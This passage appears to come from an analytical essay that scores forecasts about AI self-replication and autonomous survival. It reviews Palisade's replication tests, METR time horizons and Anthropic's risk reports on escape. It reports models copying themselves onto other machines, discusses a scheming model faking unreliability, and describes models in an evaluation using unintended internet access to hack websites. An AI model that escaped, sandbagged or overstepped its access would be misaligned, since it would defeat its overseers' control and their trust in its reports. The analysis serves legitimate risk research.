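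A second question, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), had a median answer of 5 November 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from December 2025 to October 2027. Only two people had contributed, so the forecast hardly represents a community's view. Whether they were right depends on what counts as self-replication.

| Standard | First met |
|---|---|
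| Copying itself to a machine it can already use | By 2025, in the Fudan University study |
| Breaking into a prepared machine and installing a working copy | By May 2026, in Palisade's tests |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) | No known case |

The two forecasters were too late by the first standard, about six months late by the second, and too early by the third.

The most alarming forecast came from a small prediction market, *AI Warning Signs*, where traders in April 2025 gave an 82% chance that an AI system would copy itself to 50 or more devices before 2030 without relying on continued human control. The question remains open, and Palisade's chain of three copies falls well short of 50.

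However, the fifty copies would not need to last long. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy had kept making another at that pace, there would have been 64 after six rounds, or less than five and a half hours. That assumes every attempt succeeds, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only a third of its attempts on the first practice server. Still, a fast-spreading system could reach fifty copies and settle the question in an afternoon without paying any bills. Someone could therefore agree with the 82% and still expect poor reliability to keep AI systems from supporting themselves for years.

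### Forecasts about lasting on their own

In the earliest relevant judgment, Kinniment and colleagues would not rule out ARA in the next generation of models. No system is known to have reached ARA in the three years since, but that doesn't make them wrong, because they were describing the limits of their tests and gave no probability. They also knew reliability was a problem, since they had seen their agents fail to recover from errors.

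*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is bolder. As ChristianWilliams summarises it in *Forecast AI 2027* (2025), agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, causing AI capabilities to grow explosively. The scenario describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. That description fit the real agents of 2025 well, since they could write software but still lose track of what they were doing when running a simple shop.

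In the scenario, the developers find in early 2027 that their newest model might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped, but they are unsure how well it would do over the following weeks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore expected models to be able to hack and copy themselves before they could operate reliably for long periods. Events so far fit that order, though early 2027 has not arrived.

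One forecast from early 2026 was premature. A participant in an online discussion of personality self-replicators had expected agents built on OpenClaw to spiral out of control within weeks or months, but soon conceded that this was probably wrong because the agents weren't autonomous enough yet. The participant added that the remaining gap in autonomy didn't look wide.

The post under discussion gave a more cautious estimate: a chance below 20% that self-replicating agents would cause serious harm in 2026, excluding scams that people started. Its argument was that openly available models were still bad at long tasks, so capable agents would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. With less than a month of the year left, no such harm is on public record. The argument may not hold for long, because Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, installed copies in Palisade's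 tests as often as GPT-5.4 did. However, installing a copy is a short task, and the post's argument was about long ones.

In a more official assessment in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Long autonomous operation still seemed out of reach, they noted, because leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. That same month, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. This is compatible with the half-hour figure because a 50% time horizon is the length of task a model completes about half the time, not reliably.

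Bengio and colleagues did not predict a date. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically, so their assessment of early 2026 can't be scored as a prediction about later systems.

### Forecasts about time horizons

Forecasters tended to underestimate how quickly test results would improve. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher figure because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the record would be below 40 hours.

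The forecast held up for about a month. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra explains that Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

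By November, METR had measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. That is above Cotra's January median but almost exactly the 40 hours she gave as her 80th percentile. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, while her median implied 2.3 and reaching 100 hours would take 4.3. So far, the original range has been more accurate than the correction, though the comparison is rough and a newer model could still set a higher record before the year ends.

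The results behind the revision also showed that Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of the 14 long tasks it could sometimes solve. The number of tasks it solved reliably was more useful for forecasting when agents could be left to work unsupervised.

Cotra nevertheless gives a reason to think that agents with a long time horizon could sustain much longer projects. A team can usually divide a month's work, and a year's work nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign work while others did it, and together they might be able to continue a project of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. The argument also assumes that agents succeed consistently, which a 50% horizon doesn't measure.

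When METR assessed OpenAI's models in 2025, it treated a 50% horizon of about 40 hours as roughly the minimum for rogue replication. GPT-5's horizon would have had to double about 4.1 times to reach that threshold. That would have taken until the end of 2027 at the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, or until February 2027 at the faster 2025 rate of one every 135 days. GPT-6 Astra reached the threshold by November 2026, earlier than either projection.

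As far as anyone knows, crossing the threshold did not lead to rogue replication. This is consistent with the threshold being only a minimum requirement.

### Did it help to allow for reliability?

The table sets out the main forecasts by date. Where a forecaster named no limiting skill, the third column says so.

| Forecast | Prediction | Skill treated as limiting | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
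| Metaculus, opened March 2023 | 1.8% chance of a finding that GPT-5 can replicate | None named | Almost certainly right |
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | ARA possible in the next generation | Recovering from errors, among others | No known case, but no probability to score |
| Metaculus, opened September 2024 | First self-replicating model in November 2026 | None named | Depends on the definition; two forecasters |
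| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents of 2025 unreliable in practice | Reliability | Right |
| *AI Warning Signs*, April 2025 | 82% chance of 50 copies before 2030 | None named | Unresolved |
| METR, 2025 | Rogue replication needs a horizon of about 40 hours | Completing long tasks | Horizon reached, no known replication |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Completing long software tasks | Too low |
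| Cotra, February 2026 | Horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Completing long software tasks | Too high so far |
| Online commenter, early 2026 | OpenClaw-type agents out of control within months | None at first, then autonomy | Too early, and retracted |
| Author of the self-replicator post, 2026 | Less than 20% chance of serious harm in 2026 | Long tasks on open models | No known harm so far |
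| Cotra, August 2026 | Lasting rogue deployment probably possible within six months | No single skill | Due by the end of February 2027 |

The forecasts that allowed for reliability did fairly well. *AI 2027* was right about 2025, the self-replicator post has been right so far, and the commenter who expected a quick spiral named a lack of autonomy as the reason it hadn't happened. But there are very few of these forecasts, and they come from people who read one another's work. They also mostly predicted that a disaster would not happen soon. Someone who thought identity checks would stop every agent, or that no agent would try to escape, would have an equally good record.

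Forecasters underestimated how well agents would do on long software tasks, but the one clear forecast of agents operating outside human control gave too early a date. This would happen if agents acquire impressive skills before dependable ones, or if accounts or money were the obstacle, since software tests leave those out. Forecasters could separate these explanations by predicting specific results, such as the share of agents that keep a funded account in good order for 90 days. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast.

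### Company rules as forecasts

AI companies make implicit forecasts when they decide which abilities call for extra safeguards. A company that lists replication among these abilities presumably thinks that a model might soon be capable of it and that this would matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed replication from their lists.

Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that link its models' abilities to safeguards, listed replication as a trigger for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework,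 moving replication from the tracked abilities, which can hold up a release, to a research category that can't.

Anthropic probably didn't drop the trigger because it thought replication was a long way off, since it did so just as its own risk assessments were placing less weight on its models' inability to survive alone. By then the trigger would also have made little practical difference, because Anthropic already applied ASL-3 protections to its most capable model, for reasons that included the risk of chemical and biological weapons.

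A better explanation is that Anthropic came to see replication as less harmful in itself. In its risk reports on three successive models, the company argued that an escaped model would have little power to cause a catastrophe compared with one sabotaging research from inside. It also suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. If that was the reason for the change, the change reflected a forecast about damage and has no bearing on whether reliability is the limiting skill.

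Anthropic still assesses escape in its risk reports, where it can weigh escape against everything else. It no longer has to say whether a model has crossed a set threshold, as the trigger required, so outsiders have lost a forecast they could easily have scored.

### From "it can't" to "we would catch it"

Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of a developer relying on its models' unreliability as a safeguard, and of how fast that safeguard wore out. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 published in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) considered nine ways a model acting on its own could contribute to a catastrophe, including by escaping and supporting itself. For each, it listed the reasons for reassurance and rated them weak, moderate or strong.

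The first of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous work. As evidence, Anthropic noted that the model occasionally got sums with two- or three-digit numbers wrong and had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic also cited Project Vend as a sign that agents often struggle with unfamiliar tools beyond a single computer.

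Opus 4's unreliability supported the case against escape. It would probably fail visibly far more often than it succeeded, so somebody would catch it. If it did escape, it would have trouble paying for itself while doing anything else important. The company also expected an escaped model to struggle to deal with its computing provider and any funding sources without arousing suspicion.

Opus 4's character was a weaker safeguard after an escape than before one. In Anthropic's tests, the model tried to escape by copying itself elsewhere only in unusual situations. But once it was running on an outside server with new instructions, it was very likely to continue pursuing whatever goal they set and unlikely to report its escape.

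METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with access to unpublished evidence and agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks. According to the report, METR and an internal review team both agreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises some objections, two of which concern reliability.

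A very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let Opus 4 reliably complete software tasks that need an hour of autonomous work. METR didn't think this made the model dangerous, because such a scaffold would be impractical and an hour of reliable work was still far too little.

METR's other objection was that a model might fake unreliability. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, partly because it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliable performance and partly because an unreliable model gets fewer opportunities to do harm. METR replied that a scheming model might still gain by hiding its abilities until a better moment, and that training on short tasks might do little to stop it from underperforming on long ones. If models could fake unreliability, it would be poor evidence of safety, but neither organisation believed that Opus 4 was faking it.

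The reassurance faded over the next three reports.

| Report | Main model | Weak ability to fund itself | Chance of detection | Security of the weights | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Moderate reassurance | Strong | Moderate | Very low |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Weak reassurance | Moderate | Weak | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | No longer listed | Weak | Weak | Very low, but higher than before |
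| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Not rated this way | Not rated this way | Not rated this way | Low |

The categories changed slightly between reports. In October 2025, for instance, the chance of detection included suspicion from outside suppliers, while the later ratings cover monitoring inside Anthropic. The overall ratings also apply to every kind of sabotage or misalignment in the reports, not just escape.

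Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the clearest statement by a developer that ordinary failures might stop an escaped model. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the model would shut down "for lack of funds or due to technical errors" even if nobody tried to catch it. In testing, Opus 4.6 had occasionally miscalculated dates, ignored tools it had, and deleted files by accident. But Anthropic now thought such limitations would only "somewhat" restrict a model's ability to support itself.

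None of the 16 Anthropic staff in an internal survey thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They saw lasting gaps in its ability to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and to understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Managing long tasks is close to everyday reliability, but making those trade-offs is a matter of judgment.

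Sixteen colleagues are a small and perhaps biased sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the same report's use of a staff survey to assess the risks of automated research. It concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, its questions and their framing. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6 in March, using its time-horizon measurement among other evidence.

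In April, Anthropic stopped listing Mythos Preview's weak ability to fund itself as a reason for reassurance. It still thought that keeping a hidden operation going would take sustained work "near or beyond the limits" of the model. But it had previously expected escape attempts to fail far more often than they succeeded, and now expected only that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". The two reasons it still rated moderate were that the model probably did not want to escape and that an escape would do limited damage.

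The change doesn't prove that Mythos Preview could have supported itself. Anthropic reported no test in which the model did so, and Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's four-day experiments that spring. A careful company may drop an argument that it can no longer defend well before the opposite is true. Still, Anthropic correctly warned in October 2025 that it would soon need stronger safeguards. Within about six months, it had dropped from its list an argument that it rated moderate in October.

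By August, Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company's new report also covered an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to a commentary by the blogger thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument about escape now depends mainly on detecting an attempt and limiting the harm.

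thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, and points to a recent lapse. In one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it went back through its records after the events at OpenAI.
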